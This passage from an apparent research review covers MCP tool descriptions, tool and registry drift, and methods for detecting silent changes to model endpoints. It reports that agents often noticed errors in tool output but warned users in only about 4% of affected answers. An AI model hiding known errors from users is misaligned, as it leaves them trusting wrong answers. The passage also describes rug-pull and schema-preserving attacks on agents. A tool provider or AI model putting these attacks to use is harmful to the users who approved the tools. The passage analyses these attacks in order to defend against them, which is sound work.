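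Wang and colleagues then tested whether these defects affect a model's choices. For ten servers, they had a language model write variants of the descriptions that were good or bad on one dimension at a time, and then gave GPT-4o-mini 1,000 requests. GPT-4o-mini selected the variants with good functionality 17.8% of the time and those with bad functionality 6.2% of the time. For accuracy the figures were 15.9% and 7.1%, for completeness 14.3% and 8.4%, and for conciseness 10.6% and 9.1%.

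GPT-4o-mini could not see the code, so it could not check which descriptions were accurate. It presumably preferred the accurate ones because they were precise about arguments and behaviour. If so, an equally precise false description would have done about as well, but Wang and colleagues did not test one.

In a second experiment, they assembled ten groups of five real servers with equivalent functions, such as five that manage files. They rewrote one server's description in each group to meet their standard and left the other four alone. They attached random identifiers to the tools to keep familiar names from influencing the choice. GPT-4o-mini chose the server with the rewritten description 72% of the time on average, ranging from 65% for location services to 81% for file systems. The rate was highest, at 78%, for vague requests such as "Read file" and fell to 68% for fully specified ones.

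Wang and colleagues compare the 72% with a baseline of 20%, the share each of five servers would get if the model chose at random. But models do not choose at random, and some of the original descriptions may well have drawn more requests than others. If the server was already getting 35% of requests before its description was rewritten, its share about doubled rather than more than tripled. The experiment also used a single small model and never ran the tools. Still, the share was at least 65% in all ten groups, which is hard to explain unless the wording had a large effect.

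This rewriting was more honest than the praise that Faghih and colleagues added, since it corrected errors and documented side effects. A provider can therefore also win calls by describing a good tool carefully. But inventing details takes a provider about as much effort as reporting them accurately, and invented details can make a tool sound better than it is.

### Better descriptions on real tasks

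A model may choose a tool more often without achieving more with it. Hasan and colleagues tested this on MCP-Universe, a benchmark of 231 tasks in six domains, including finance, navigation and web search. Programs check the results, so a well-phrased wrong answer does not pass.

GPT-4.1-mini first rewrote each description from the original text and the input schema. The researchers did not trust it to invent examples or find all of the limitations, so they ran the tools. For each tool, they wrote at least one task that should succeed and one that should return an error or nothing. They asked the Yahoo Finance price tool for Salesforce's share price on 2 December 2020 alone and got an empty response, because the tool needs different start and end dates. They then gave the run logs to the model, which added the findings to the final description.

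| Model | Tasks completed, before and after | Average steps, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% → 29.4% | 5.24 → 8.08 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 19.9% → 26.0% | 7.78 → 14.06 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% → 25.3% | 7.33 → 14.79 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 15.6% → 21.2% | 9.46 → 6.97 |

The median gain was 5.85 percentage points, and the median number of steps rose by 67%. Agents also passed more of the separate checks within each task, so some of the extra steps led to partial progress. Of the 24 combinations of model and domain, 13 improved and 4 (16.67%) got worse. The other 7 stayed the same or could not run.

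The evidence that better descriptions help is stronger than the evidence that they do harm. In finance, all four models improved, by 15 to 32.5 points. Judging by the percentages, three of the four declines amount to a single task each. The fourth, GLM-4.5's drop from 27.3% to 18.2% in web search, may have a cause other than the new descriptions. Hasan and colleagues replaced the benchmark's search server but took GLM-4.5's baseline from the benchmark's original publication.

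The rise in steps could come from the longer descriptions, from differences between the two teams' set-ups, or from both. For three of the models, the "before" figures come from that earlier publication. Hasan and colleagues ran both conditions themselves only for Qwen3-Next-80B, and its steps fell by 26% while its success rate rose. But because of its limited context, that model received a shorter version of the descriptions, without examples or parameter explanations, so its result doesn't show which explanation is right.

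Shorter versions sometimes worked better in direct comparisons too. GPT-4.1 completed 57.5% of the finance tasks with the full descriptions but 67.5% with only the purpose and guidelines. The guidelines for the share price tool included a useful warning to set the end date a day late, because the tool returns the previous day's closing price. The limitations section, which the shorter version omitted, contained a muddled remark from the rewriting model that "this contradiction requires disambiguation". In navigation, the full descriptions did better, at 31% against 20%. No combination of components was best everywhere, although removing the examples never made a statistically significant difference.

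### Missing documentation

Researchers can also measure what information in a description contributes by removing it. In *More Vulnerable than You Think*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write full documentation for 551 tools. They then removed the description of what each tool does, the descriptions of its parameters, or both, and ran nine models on 212 tasks.

Removing both the function and parameter descriptions lowered completion rates by only 2.5 to 6.3 percentage points. GPT-4o fell from 64.9% to 62.4%, and Qwen2.5-72B from 62.0% to 56.9%. Xiong and colleagues suggest that stronger models infer a tool's function from its name and the names of its arguments. For eight of the nine models, removing the parameter descriptions hurt performance more than removing the function descriptions, probably because it is easier to guess what a tool called `get_weather` does than what value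 a parameter called `period` takes.

These are old models, and current ones are presumably better at guessing. The experiment does not show how wrong documentation affects a model. A model may guess sensibly when the documentation leaves something out, but it has less reason to guess when given a clear but false instruction.

In a second experiment relevant to that problem, Xiong and colleagues stopped agents partway through a task, inserted a mistaken tool call, and let them continue. Agents usually recovered from a call to the wrong tool but did much worse after a wrong argument value. Qwen2.5-72B lost only 0.1 points after a wrong tool but 13 after a wrong value, and InternLM2.5-7B lost 23.3 after a wrong value. GPT-4o was an exception, losing less than 4 points in every condition. A wrong value can still return a normal-looking result, and Xiong and colleagues observed that agents tended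 to trust such results and continue. Wrong parameter meanings were the most common accuracy defect in Wang and colleagues' data, and a description with that defect would lead an agent to pass wrong values.

### Tools that return wrong answers

An agent could make up for an untrue description if it noticed that the tool was failing. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested this with 14 models and three tools: a web search, a code executor, and a sub-agent (another model that summarises documents on request). They let each tool run, then altered the part of its output that mattered. For instance, a search for the German chancellor might return pages naming Olaf Scholz, who no longer holds the office.

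Agents repeated plausible errors of this kind in their final answers 68.0% of the time for web search, 40.1% for the sub-agent and 35.5% for the code executor. Some of that is reasonable, since people give agents a search tool to correct outdated memory. Yang and colleagues therefore measured an override rate, which counts only questions that the model had answered correctly without the tool. It was 56.4% for search, 26.8% for the sub-agent and 33.5% for the code executor. Without search, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II after receiving altered search results.

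Agents sometimes accepted cruder errors too. They accepted an unrelated value, such as "11" as the name of the chancellor, in 12.6% of runs, and they accepted 24.5% of calculations that were wrong by a factor of two or more. In a smaller version of the search test, four stronger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) adopted about half of the plausible errors.

Agents often notice a problem with a tool's output. Nearly every model called the code executor more often when the executor's output was wrong. Yang and colleagues could read the full reasoning of two Qwen models. In the runs where these models answered with the executor's wrong number, they mentioned a conflict 88% to 96% of the time, and in most of those runs they had also written down the right number. But across the search and code tests, agents warned the user about the error in only 4.2% of the answers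 that contained one. Excluding Muse Glimmer-30B, the figure was 1.5%.

Yang and colleagues altered every response in the same way, so calling the tool again could not have helped much. The test is harsh but not unrealistic, since a tool with a faulty implementation will usually fail the same way each time. *AgentNoiseBench* adds noise to existing benchmarks while keeping every task solvable, and its results also vary with the kind of noise.

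Six models adopted 40.2% of the altered calculations when these came from the code executor, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same output in a message. Yang and colleagues point out that the models also had different access to tools in the two situations, so the source may not explain the whole gap. Even so, the models could catch these arithmetic errors, yet often adopted them when a tool had produced them. For search results and summaries, the source made little difference.

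Instructions helped a little. Telling the agent to verify conflicting results with further calls reduced adoption of the executor's errors from 40.2% to 30.4%, and of search errors from 75.4% to 70.0%, with almost no loss of accuracy when the tools worked. Telling it to compare results with its own knowledge reduced adoption of search errors further, to 67.6%, but also made it reject some correct results. Labeling search results as low-reliability reduced adoption of their errors to 70.3%, compared with 74.9% when the labels said high reliability.

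These labels changed the models' choices far less than praise did in Faghih and colleagues' experiment. But the models in that experiment lost nothing by picking the more impressive-sounding of two identical tools, whereas an agent that rejects its only search tool has to answer from memory.

### Would better descriptions solve the problem?

Clearer text helps when an agent would otherwise misuse a working tool. The finance tasks are good evidence of this, as is the earlier case where the model began requesting the right date range once the description named the arguments. But a language model that rewrites a description using only the existing text cannot correct its errors. If the original describes a cloud search that nobody built, the new version will probably include clear guidelines on when to use it.

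How much a claim should persuade anyone depends on whether the provider would have made it anyway. Let $A$ mean that the tool has some ability and $D$ that its description claims so. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{\Pr(A \mid D)}{\Pr(\neg A \mid D)} = \frac{\Pr(D \mid A)}{\Pr(D \mid \neg A)} \times \frac{\Pr(A)}{\Pr(\neg A)}.$$

The first fraction on the right is the ratio of how often providers make the claim when it is true to how often they make it when it is false. If the two rates are equal, the fraction is 1 and reading the description should not change how likely anyone thinks the claim is. Better wording makes $D$ easier to understand, but it raises this fraction only if writing it also forces the provider to check the claim.

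Ordinary use exposes some errors in tool descriptions. If a description gives the wrong name for a required argument, calls fail and somebody is likely to correct the description. Ordinary use doesn't prompt a correction when a tool's results are merely worse than promised, or when the tool skips a confirmation step that its description mentions. The most trustworthy additions in Hasan and colleagues' rewritten descriptions came from running the tools, but their reliability depended on only a few runs.

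Faghih and colleagues propose that agents should choose tools partly by their record of past use, either the agent's own or a community's. Such a record is harder to fake than a description, but a new tool has none, and ranking tools by number of calls would mostly favor those with the most persuasive descriptions. Counting successes would be better, but someone would have to verify them independently, because agents like those in Yang and colleagues' tests would log many wrong answers as completed tasks.

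## Records of how tools change after publication

In GitHub's MCP server, the tool `create_repository` creates a public repository by default in version 1.3 and a private one in version 1.4. Both versions accept a call that contains only a name. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, confirmed the change by sending that call to both unmodified releases and recording what each one asked GitHub to do. Microsoft's server for its Azure cloud had a similar reversal between two beta releases. If the caller did not mention public network access, the older release enabled it and the newer one disabled it.

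Drift is a change in a component's behaviour or description after its provider published it or a user tested or approved it. Some drift is an improvement, such as GitHub's safer new default. Drift is dangerous because a model may read one version's description and have another version carry out its call. For example, a model that has read version 1.4's description can correctly leave out the `private` argument when the user wants a private repository. But if version 1.3 receives the call, it creates a public repository. Nothing in an ordinary MCP call identifies which version's description the model read, so neither side can detect the mismatch.

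Kim and Kang produced this mix-up with routine operations. They ran two copies of each version behind a load balancer, a program that distributes requests among copies of a server. Every call written for version 1.4 that reached version 1.3 requested a public repository. Rolling a server back to the older version had the same effect. A call can also go out of date while it waits for a person to approve it. In a test with a made-up tool, Kim and Kang changed the default recipient while 12 calls were waiting, and all 12 went to the new recipient.

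Sending each client to the same version every time worked as a precaution, and so did stating `private: true` in the call instead of relying on the default. Stating the value takes little effort and is sensible for any setting that matters. Keeping each client on one version may become less common. Model Context Protocol (2026) presents it as an advantage of the July 2026 revision that a remote server can now run behind a plain round-robin load balancer, which passes requests to each copy in turn. During an update, that arrangement can send a client's consecutive calls to different versions.

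GitHub's change was visible in the description, but DBHub, a server for querying databases, changed its behaviour while its description stayed the same. In read-only mode, version 0.22.2 accepted a call that altered the database, and version 0.22.6 rejected the same call in all five of Kim and Kang's runs. The update fixed a fault, but comparing the two descriptions would not have revealed the fault or the fix, and a user who moved back to the older version would have lost the protection without any warning.

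### How often registry entries change

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) measured drift in the official MCP registry, using a full download from August 2026 that contained 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records going back to September 2025. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, their software packages or the address of their remote server. Kraishan classed the changes at 40.6% of these servers as silent, meaning that the identifiers stayed the same while the meaning or destination changed. The remote address had moved to a different host for 370 servers (4.2%).

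Kraishan counted every rewritten description as a silent change, so the 40.6% includes providers who made harmless edits, such as correcting a typo. Most of the 370 moves were probably routine migrations, as Kraishan acknowledges. But a hostile takeover would look the same in the registry, and the protocol does not notify an installed client that its requests now go to another host.

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, studied 120 snapshots of the same registry over 89 days, from 30 April to 28 July 2026. Bharti computed a fingerprint of each entry, a short string that changes if any character of the text does, and compared it between snapshots. Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries had changed in some way, and 3.3% had a new description.

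These figures are not directly comparable with Kraishan's 51.1% because the two studies use different denominators and cover different periods. According to Model Context Protocol, a provider cannot edit a version's registry entry after publishing it, so any change requires a new version. Kraishan left out the 12,743 servers with a single version, which could not have changed, while Bharti included such servers. Dividing Kraishan's counts by the whole registry brings the results much closer together.

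| Share of all servers | Census, up to 11 months | Panel, 30 days | Panel, 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any recorded change | 21.0% | 11.9% | 19.1% |
| Changed description | 15.0% | 3.3% | 6.9% |

The 21.0% and 19.1% figures are close partly by coincidence. Bharti's fingerprint covers the whole entry, so it probably changes when the version number does, whereas Kraishan ignored version numbers. The 89-day figures are also based on the small number of servers in the registry early on. The figures for descriptions differ more, partly because the census covers a longer period and partly because many providers edit their entries very early. In Kraishan's data, the median server that changed did so on the day it first appeared.

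Kraishan concludes from this that a user's review at installation typically describes a server that has already changed that day. But that applies only to someone who installs a server on the day it is published. In Bharti's data, servers change much less often as they get older. In the one group that Bharti could follow from the first week to the tenth, the rate fell from 20.2 to 6.9 changes per 1,000 server-days.

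Kraishan also found that servers with a silent change had about three times the odds of a serious security finding in a scan of their code. This is weak evidence that silent changes indicate security problems, because the comparison does not adjust for code size, a strong predictor of such findings in Kraishan's data, and a hand check confirmed only 56% of the scanner's findings.

### Why a daily rate overstates drift

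On the median day, 1.465% of the entries in Bharti's panel changed. It is tempting to turn that into a forecast. If every entry had this chance of changing each day, the share that had changed after 30 days would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.01465)^{30} \approx 35.8\%.$$

That is three times the 11.9% that Bharti observed. The same few servers keep changing, but the formula treats each day's changes as randomly spread across all entries. If the same three servers in a catalogue of 200 change every day, the daily rate is 1.5%, and the share that has changed after a month is still 1.5%.

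This pattern is milder in the registry. Of the 18,748 servers in this part of the analysis, three quarters never changed during the 89 days, while the busiest 5% produced 61% of all changes. The 15,805 changes affected 4,652 servers, but would have affected roughly 10,700 if they had fallen at random across all the servers. The forecast also gets worse with time. At 89 days the formula gives 73.1%, nearly four times the observed 19.1%.

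A more serious limitation is that neither study contains tool descriptions. The registry does not store a server's tool names, tool descriptions or input schemas, and none of Kraishan's 72,606 version records has them. The description in a registry entry covers the whole server in at most 100 characters. The provider of a remote server can therefore rewrite every tool without changing the entry. The three quarters of servers that had stable listings in Bharti's study may well include some whose tools changed.

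### Changes in the tools themselves

For *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) installed successive versions of 515 servers from npm, the main package registry for JavaScript, and compared each server's first set of tools with its latest. Of the original tools, 32.5% had changed and another 22.1% were gone. These totals cover the full histories of servers of different ages, so they can't be converted into a monthly rate. They do suggest that tool definitions change considerably more than registry blurbs.

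Remote servers also stop working. Liu and colleagues tested 1,869 of them from the hosting platform Smithery every week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth, which means the number of working servers fell by more than a quarter. They attribute most of the decline to updates that broke compatibility, but the errors, mainly "bad request" and "internal server error", could also come from abandoned projects or from changes on Smithery's side.

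Liu and colleagues then tested how well agents cope with changed tools. They had a language model write 201 tasks for 123 servers and kept only those it rated as solvable with the available tools. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, acted as the developers and changed the servers' code over five rounds, for example by adding a tool, changing an argument or rewriting a description. It had instructions to preserve the original functions. A language model judge read the record of each run and scored the agent's results from 1 to 10. In a smaller test with 86 tasks, they replaced the current servers with real older versions.

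| Model | Original tools | After five rounds of changes | Current real versions | Older real versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 | 7.56 | 6.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 | 7.33 | 6.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 | 7.40 | 7.10 |

The two tests by Liu and colleagues are better evidence that a score obtained with one version of a tool does not carry over to another than that updates confuse agents. The team concludes that even the best models struggle to adapt to evolving tools, but agents did worse with the newer tools only in the simulation. In the real test, they did worse with the older ones. The agents also began each task afresh, so they had no old habits to unlearn. In both tests, the scores were lower when agents used tools other than the ones for which the team had written and screened the tasks.

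In one of their cases, an update did cause harm. A user wanted the morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai, and the original ticket tool returned every train between the two cities. The altered description included a note that another tool could supply station codes. The agent looked up the codes, searched between one station in each city, and missed the other trains, although the ticket tool could still have answered the original query.

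Adding a tool lowered scores by 0.96 points on average, rewriting a tool's description by 0.81, and removing a tool by only 0.13. An agent may therefore do worse with a tool that has not changed, because the provider has added another. Giving GPT-5.4 a memory module raised its score on the altered servers from 6.24 to 6.71, recovering about half of the loss.

A newer benchmark, *Δτ-Bench* (2026), simulates a large collection of tools whose owners retire and replace them independently. The strongest model or agent program completed 42.3% of the tasks. Agents also have to find the right tools, so the low score does not measure the effect of drift alone.

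### Pinning and its cost

The usual defence is pinning, which means recording a fingerprint of the approved version and refusing or re-checking anything that differs. *ETDI* (2025), an early proposal for signed tool definitions, gives an example of the attack it is meant to stop, which security researchers call a rug pull. A user approves a tool called "Daily Wallpaper v1.0". The provider later changes it to search the user's documents for financial keywords and upload what it finds, but keeps the name and version number so that the client does not ask for approval again.

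Pinning is safe, but it also blocks harmless calls, because a fingerprint shows that something changed, not whether the change matters. Kim and Kang tested this on six calls to the GitHub server that were still pending when its version changed. Three would have created a private repository under either version, and the other three would have created a public one instead of a private one under the new version. Pinning to the exact version stopped all six. Their system, which works out the effect of each call under the new version, completed the three harmless calls and blocked the others. But it needs a person to write and review a profile of each tool's code. The profiles for four products handled 29 of 32 releases, and the other three releases needed human review.

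Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027), in *SchemaCaps*, looked for a cheaper compromise that uses only the input schema. Developers usually ask whether an update is backward compatible, meaning that every old call remains valid. A user who has approved a tool has reason to ask the opposite question, whether the update permits calls that the old version would have refused. If $[S]$ is the set of calls that the old schema accepts and $[S']$ the set that the new one accepts, the two conditions are

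$$\text{compatible: } [S] \subseteq [S'] \qquad\qquad \text{no wider: } [S'] \subseteq [S].$$

Version 0.1.34 of Desktop Commander, a server that lets an agent run commands on the user's machine, accepted a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 also accepted `shell`, which sets the program that interprets the command. Old calls still worked, but users who had restricted which commands the agent could run had written those restrictions for one shell, and the agent could now choose another.

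The second condition isn't quite enough, because two schemas can accept the same calls but give them different meanings. If a provider changes the default for an optional argument, a call that omits the argument remains valid but does something different, as in GitHub's case. Ameur and colleagues therefore compare the values that take effect, including declared defaults, and their rule requires a new approval if a default changes. The rule cannot detect a default that exists only in the code.

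Researchers installed 604 releases of 39 public servers and compared each release with the next. The input schemas of tools present in both releases changed 1,197 times. Of these changes, 580 were backward compatible, and 412 of the 580 widened what a call may do.

Most of those 412 changes gave an agent little new power. By default the rule treats every argument as potentially dangerous, so a new `limit` argument for the number of search results counts as a widening. When the researchers labelled arguments by hand, they found at least 76 changes that added or widened an argument controlling what the tool acts on, where data goes or how something runs. An automatic labeller had flagged 84 such changes, and two packages accounted for 62 of them. The 39 servers were official or popular, not a random sample, so the figures are better for comparing the burden of the rules than for estimating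 how common such changes are.

| When the client asks for a new approval | Approvals needed | Compatible widenings accepted silently |
|---|---|---|
| Any part of the tool's definition changes | 2,004 | 0 |
| The input schema changes | 1,197 | 0 |
| The new schema accepts calls that the old one refused | 693 | A few |
| SchemaCaps: a call may gain new effective values | 645 | 0 |
| An old call may stop working | 617 | 412 |

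The compatibility rule in the last row requires the fewest approvals, but for the wrong changes. It requires approval for 333 changes that only restrict a tool and for none of the 412 compatible changes that widen one. SchemaCaps requires only 28 more approvals in total and covers all 412 widening changes. Over the 565 pairs of successive releases, pinning the full definition requires an average of about 3.5 approvals per update, compared with about 1.1 for SchemaCaps.

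Part of this saving comes from ignoring prose, since 807 of the 2,004 approvals under full pinning were for changes to only a description or title. Those changes can matter, because one sentence in a description made the train-ticket agent go wrong, and tool poisoning can happen without a change to the schema. A client that uses SchemaCaps should probably also keep a fingerprint of the prose and have a model screen the rewrites so that a person sees only the suspicious ones.

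Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight products in September 2026 and could determine how six of them behave when an approved tool's schema widens. None of the six asked for a new approval. Microsoft's VS Code, for instance, ties an approval to the tool's name, so the approval still applies if anything else about the tool changes. One software kit offers an optional check that flags every change. One scanner pinned the description but not the schema, and has since dropped the feature. Asking more often has a drawback, since people who see hundreds of approval requests tend to click through them. Ameur and colleagues acknowledge that even 645 requests may be too many, and they did not test their rule on users.

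### What a fingerprint of the description misses

No rule in the table would have caught DBHub's change, because a fingerprint of a description covers only its text. Ameur and colleagues staged an attack that changed a tool's behaviour but not its schema, and it succeeded against every rule they tried.

Even if a local user goes further and pins the software package, a tool's behaviour can still change. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded the responses of 59 tools on 16 real servers to a fixed set of harmless requests, then repeated the requests eleven times over eleven weeks. The responses of seven tools changed by more than their normal variation, although the version numbers of all 16 servers stayed the same throughout.

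Three of the seven were weather tools, whose responses changed because the weather did. The fourth recommends pages from Amazon's cloud documentation. After one day its responses differed slightly from the originals, and after 55 days they had nothing in common with them by the researchers' measure, although two other tools on the same server did not change. Chen and colleagues traced the change to the online service that the tool queries. The other three changed when the researchers reinstalled the same version of the tools' servers. The servers' developers had not pinned the version of a library they used, so reinstalling brought in a copy with differently worded error messages.

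None of these changes was malicious, and only the change to the documentation tool would worry most users. But they show that a tool pinned to one version can still behave differently if a live service it uses or one of its dependencies changes. A tool that relies on a hosted model, for example, can change whenever the vendor updates the model. A lockfile, which records the exact version of every dependency, prevents dependencies from changing, but users have no equivalent for live services.

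Chen and colleagues propose fingerprinting a tool's behaviour. When a user first approves a tool, their program, ProbeID, stores the tool's responses to up to 512 generated requests. It later repeats some or all of those requests and rejects the tool if the responses differ too much. To test this, they secretly replaced tools on four servers with altered versions that had identical descriptions, and gave an agent 16 tasks. Without ProbeID, 93 of the 1,476 calls they could verify returned wrong values, affecting 15 tasks, compared with 20 of 1,159 calls, affecting 9 tasks, when it was used. The agent completed every task in both conditions by the benchmark's measure, so monitoring task success alone would not have revealed the wrong values.

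All 20 remaining errors came from two tools. One computes the determinant of a matrix that the caller has stored under a name. The generated requests used names that didn't exist, so the genuine tool and the altered one returned the same error message. The other converts units in batches, and none of the seven requests the program could generate used a conversion that had changed. More requests of the same kind would not have helped in either case. A behavioural fingerprint also misses changes that don't affect the response, such as when a weather tool starts storing its users' queries.

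### When to check again

A new version number is a fair reason to check a tool again, even if the first number in it hasn't changed. Many developers follow semantic versioning, a convention in which the first number goes up when a release breaks existing uses. However, *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), a review of research on software packages, reports that 61 of 64 breaking changes that caused actual failures in npm packages came in releases that did not raise that number. More than half came from indirect dependencies, which the user's own version settings may not cover. The MCP registry recommends semantic versioning but accepts any version string.

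Bharti compared three other policies for screening the descriptions in the official registry, which had about 19,000 entries. The screener can recheck an entry when its fingerprint changes, check every entry on a schedule, or focus on the entries that have changed most.

| Policy | Checks needed | Changed descriptions it misses |
|---|---|---|
| When the description's fingerprint changes | About 39 a day | None, if the copy is current |
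| Every entry weekly | About 2,700 a day | Those since the last check, up to 7 days |
| Every entry monthly | About 630 a day | Those since the last check, up to 30 days |
| The 5% with the most past changes | About 950 a round | About 80% among known servers, 90% overall |

The concentration of changes favors the last policy, and past changes do predict future ones. A server whose description had changed in the first half of the panel had a 13.8% chance of another change in the second half, compared with 2.8% for the rest. But only 5% of servers had an earlier description change to base a ranking on. About half of the later changes were on servers that joined the registry after Bharti drew up the ranking, so it could not have included them.

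For descriptions, checking when the fingerprint changes is the best of the three. It needs the fewest checks and responds soonest, but it depends on having a current copy of the text. Bharti found that 747 of the 18,543 verdicts issued by a working scanner, about 4%, applied to descriptions that were no longer in the registry. Roughly half of the 747 were already out of date when issued, because the scanner was reading an old copy. Only 13 had passed their expiry date, so waiting for verdicts to expire would have caught almost none of them.

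MCP now requires a server to state how many milliseconds a client may treat its list of tools as fresh, a change proposed in *TTL for List Results* (McCaffrey, 2026). After that time, the client should fetch the list again when it next needs it. The server can also send a notification if the list changes sooner. The stated time is only a hint, and a careless or hostile provider can set it far too high. A client can ignore it and fetch the list more often to catch changes sooner. A new copy of the list shows whether the descriptions have changed, but not whether the code has.

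Changes in behaviour can be found only by running the tool again, and retesting on a schedule is the only policy that doesn't depend on a visible sign of change. A local tool with pinned dependencies and no outside service needs little retesting until its package or environment changes. For a remote tool, or a local one that calls a remote service, the user should save some test queries with known answers and repeat them on a schedule, more often in a server's first weeks.

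The right interval is still a guess, and so is how long any test result stays valid. Bharti's rates describe registry text, and Chen and colleagues' 59 tools are too few to give a general rate for behaviour. Their documentation tool shows why each comparison should use the originally approved responses, not the previous week's. Its distance from the original responses rose gradually from 0.60 on the 25th day to 0.67 on the 48th, on a scale from 0 to 1. A user who compared each result only with the previous one might have accepted every change.

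## Monitoring of models behind an unchanged name

An agent usually reaches its model through an endpoint, an address on a provider's servers that accepts text and returns the model's reply. The user has no package to pin, only a name such as `deepseek-chat`. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that DeepSeek kept that name in service for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. A test of `deepseek-chat` run at the start of that period was therefore a test of a different model from the one in service at the end.

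A provider can change what an endpoint does by replacing the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up), compressing them to save money (quantization), updating the serving software, rewriting a hidden system prompt, adjusting a safety filter or routing requests to different hardware. Abraham and Bucknall call a change like this a silent update if it affects what users see and the provider doesn't disclose it.

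### Anthropic's bugs of August 2025

Some changes are accidental. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. According to Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), the first bug began on 5 August and its effect on Claude Sonnet 4 grew from 29 August. InfoQ (2025) summarises Anthropic's later, full account of three overlapping bugs. A routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, on 31 August. A misconfiguration on some servers corrupted the output of Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 for four days and of Sonnet 4 for nine. A compiler bug affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

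Anthropic had not replaced any of these models, and it denied ever reducing quality to cope with demand. Willison (2025) quotes the company's admission that its own evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Even with access to its own servers, Anthropic needed weeks and help from users to find the bugs. A customer who tested a model only once, before connecting it to an agent, would not have found them.

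### Comparing two samples of replies

A user cannot detect a change just by checking whether today's reply matches last week's, because models choose their words partly at random. For every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, the model computes a score $z_i$. The serving software converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

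The temperature $T$ controls how randomly the software picks each token. When $T$ is close to zero, the software nearly always picks the token with the highest score. Even the scores vary slightly between identical requests, because servers process requests in batches and the other requests in a batch affect the arithmetic. Detection methods therefore test whether two samples of replies could plausibly have come from the same distribution.

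Model Equality Testing (MET), by Irena Gao and colleagues, needs only the text of the replies. The user collects several replies to each of a fixed set of prompts, and later collects a second sample. MET measures the similarity $k$ of two replies by how many positions in them match, and then computes

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)],$$

where $x$ and $x'$ come from the first sample and $y$ and $y'$ from the second. If nothing has changed, replies from different samples are as similar as replies from the same sample, and the result is close to zero.

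The user also needs to know how large a result chance alone could produce. A permutation test can estimate this by mixing the two samples, splitting the mixture at random and recomputing the statistic, perhaps a thousand times. If the real result is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, it is significant at the usual 5% level.

### Tracking a single token

Sampling whole replies is an expensive way to estimate probabilities that some providers will report directly. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and request one token of output, along with the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. They repeat the request, average each token's log-probability within each sample, and compute the mean difference between the samples:

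$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|,$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens observed and $\bar{a}_i$ is the average for token $i$. A permutation test then shows whether $S$ is too large to be chance.

Prompting a model with just the letter "x" can reveal a change in how it writes code. Further training or quantization typically alters all of a model's weights, which slightly shifts its output probabilities even on unrelated prompts. On small models, this method could detect a single step of further training.

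The method's main weakness is that many endpoints don't return the log-probabilities it needs. Of the 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 164 (23%) returned them. Providers can also make the method more expensive by requiring longer outputs. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models when users reached them through OpenRouter.

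### Prompts on which the model is nearly undecided

For endpoints that return only text, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, developed B3IT, short for Black-Box Border Input Tracking. A border input is a prompt for which two or more tokens are tied, or almost tied, as the likeliest first token of the reply. If only two tokens matter and their scores differ by $\delta$, the first has probability

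$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\delta/T}}.$$

When a model chooses between two answers with equal logits, it gives each one 50% of the time at any temperature. At a temperature of 0.01, a logit gap of 0.05 makes it give the higher-scoring answer 99.3% of the time. A change to the model too small to affect most replies can therefore turn an even split into the same answer nearly every time.

B3IT works in three steps:

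1. Send many one-token prompts at temperature zero, three times each, and keep five that produced more than one answer.
2. Send each of those five prompts 50 times and record the mix of answers.
3. At every later check, send each prompt three more times and compare the new mix with the recorded one.

Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, but rounding and fluctuations between requests make them fairly common. The researchers found border inputs on up to 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched.

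Three replies per prompt is a small sample. If two replies are equally likely, all three samples from an unchanged model will agree a quarter of the time. In live monitoring, the team therefore averaged the results over the prompts and counted a change only if it lasted at least four days. They found changes on 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days. In one case, the hosting company Together AI had announced in its changelog that on 29 January it redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different, larger model.

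| Method | What the endpoint must return | Cost of hourly monitoring for a year | Detection score (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | Text | $332 | 0.88 |
| MET | Text | $146 | 0.67 |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities | $0.14 | 0.92 |
| B3IT | Text, with border inputs available | $2.20 | 0.90 |

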